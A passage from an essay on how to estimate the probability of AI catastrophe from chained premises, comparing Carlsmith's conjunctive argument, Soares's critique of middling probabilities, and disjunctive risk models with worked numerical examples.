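Harms sees a similar problem in Bentham's Bulldog's argument. Some of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting more sophisticated methods to work if today's training fails, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, rely on methods he has already assumed failed. If removing those reasons lowered his probability that the more sophisticated methods work from 70% to 40%, the probability of the premise that they also fail would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. His estimate of the risk from misalignment would double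 to 5.2%, and that premise's ceiling factor would halve from 3.3 to 1.7.

The Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He says he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thinks Trump was almost certain to pass the later stages once he had passed the first few, whereas even a misaligned AI that arrives without warning might not kill everyone. He also thinks people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't answer the specific complaint about reinforcement learning, because someone can say they have assumed a failure and still rely on arguments that depended on success.

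Soares's criticism of Carlsmith is mostly about middling probabilities. He says that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about n premises will give each about 50% and end up with an overall estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between those figures, so Soares worries that it comes mainly from the format. Soares's own quick figures gave 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise one, and he took the gap as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

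An author who is reluctant to give high probabilities will overestimate how much confirming a very likely premise can raise her estimate. Suppose she gives 80% to each of six premises, though four of them should be at 98%. Her total is 26%, so confirming those four could apparently multiply it by 2.4. The correct total is 59%, and confirming them could multiply it by only 1.08. If they are confirmed, most of the rise in her estimate will correct her earlier underestimate.

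Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do need many separate things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be eaten by a shark while being struck by lightning. An author has to judge how many separate uncertainties an argument contains, and if one underlying fact connects several premises, that fact should become a premise itself. In Silver's case, it might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. In the model above, it is whether the world is fragile. With that listed as its own premise, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ for fragile worlds plus a tiny amount for robust ones. The total is 26.6%, and nobody has to guess how the conditional probabilities should rise.

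For AI, Carlsmith suggested a few facts of this kind, such as AI capabilities increasing very rapidly, civilisation responding with general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw little connection between how easy alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives, so he wouldn't expect all six probabilities to rise towards 100%.

The reviewers' figures offer some evidence about dependence between the premises. The six premises form 15 pairs, and the reviewers' log-odds are positively correlated in 13 of them. Independent coin tosses would give 13 or more positive results only 0.4% of the time, but these results aren't independent, because all 15 come from the same small group of people and each premise appears in five pairs. One or two unusually worried or unworried reviewers could produce most of the pattern.

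Even with a thousand reviewers, the correlation would show how opinions vary between people, not whether any one person had misjudged how the premises depend on each other. Each reviewer was already supposed to give conditional probabilities. A pessimistic reviewer and an optimistic one could both have done this perfectly, and their answers would still be correlated across premises because the pessimist would tend to give higher probabilities throughout. The correlation matters more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust. Each premise that came true would give that reader a reason to trust the pessimist more, so the reader's conditional probabilities for later premises should rise, as they do in the model.

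The criticism alone therefore can't show that a particular figure is too low. Carlsmith's superforecasters used the same six-premise format but gave much lower figures than he did for the last three premises. If Soares is right about those premises, most of their headroom isn't real. If the superforecasters are right, the premises have more headroom than Carlsmith thought. Either way, the ceiling factors of the earlier premises stay the same, because the later figures cancel out.

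### Arguments joined by "or"

Carlsmith also stated his argument in terms of survival, giving the probability that each premise is false. Soares replied that this doesn't remove the bias, because humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Probabilities near 50% for each premise therefore push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He said an author should also try listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, to counter the bias.

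In his illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. Treating optional conditions as necessary makes the estimate of survival too low, just as ignoring other routes to catastrophe makes the estimate of catastrophe too low.

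*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's list, where every condition must hold, with a 2022 essay in which Soares treats any one of several conditions as enough to cause a catastrophe. With a list like Soares's, middling probabilities make the risk look too high. Six independent routes at 50% each give a 98.4% chance of catastrophe. Harms gives a similar example for survival, in which a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence feels reasonable for any one year, but using it for each of the next hundred years gives a 63% risk over the century.

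The effects of confirmation and refutation are also reversed. Suppose three independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 5%, so the total probability of catastrophe is 14.3%. Refuting one route lowers the total only to 9.8%, but proving that one will happen raises it to 100%. Ruling out a single scenario will therefore do little to reassure someone who believes this kind of argument, whereas refuting any one premise will greatly reassure someone who believes Carlsmith's kind.

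Most worries about AI combine shared premises with alternative routes to harm. Every route may require advanced AI to be feasible, but misuse, misalignment and gradual disempowerment each depend on different further premises. An author can multiply the probabilities of the premises within each route, then combine the routes, subtracting any overlap to avoid counting the same futures twice. Refuting feasibility then removes nearly all the risk, while refuting alignment difficulty removes only part of it. How much confirming a premise can raise the estimate depends on how many routes need it.
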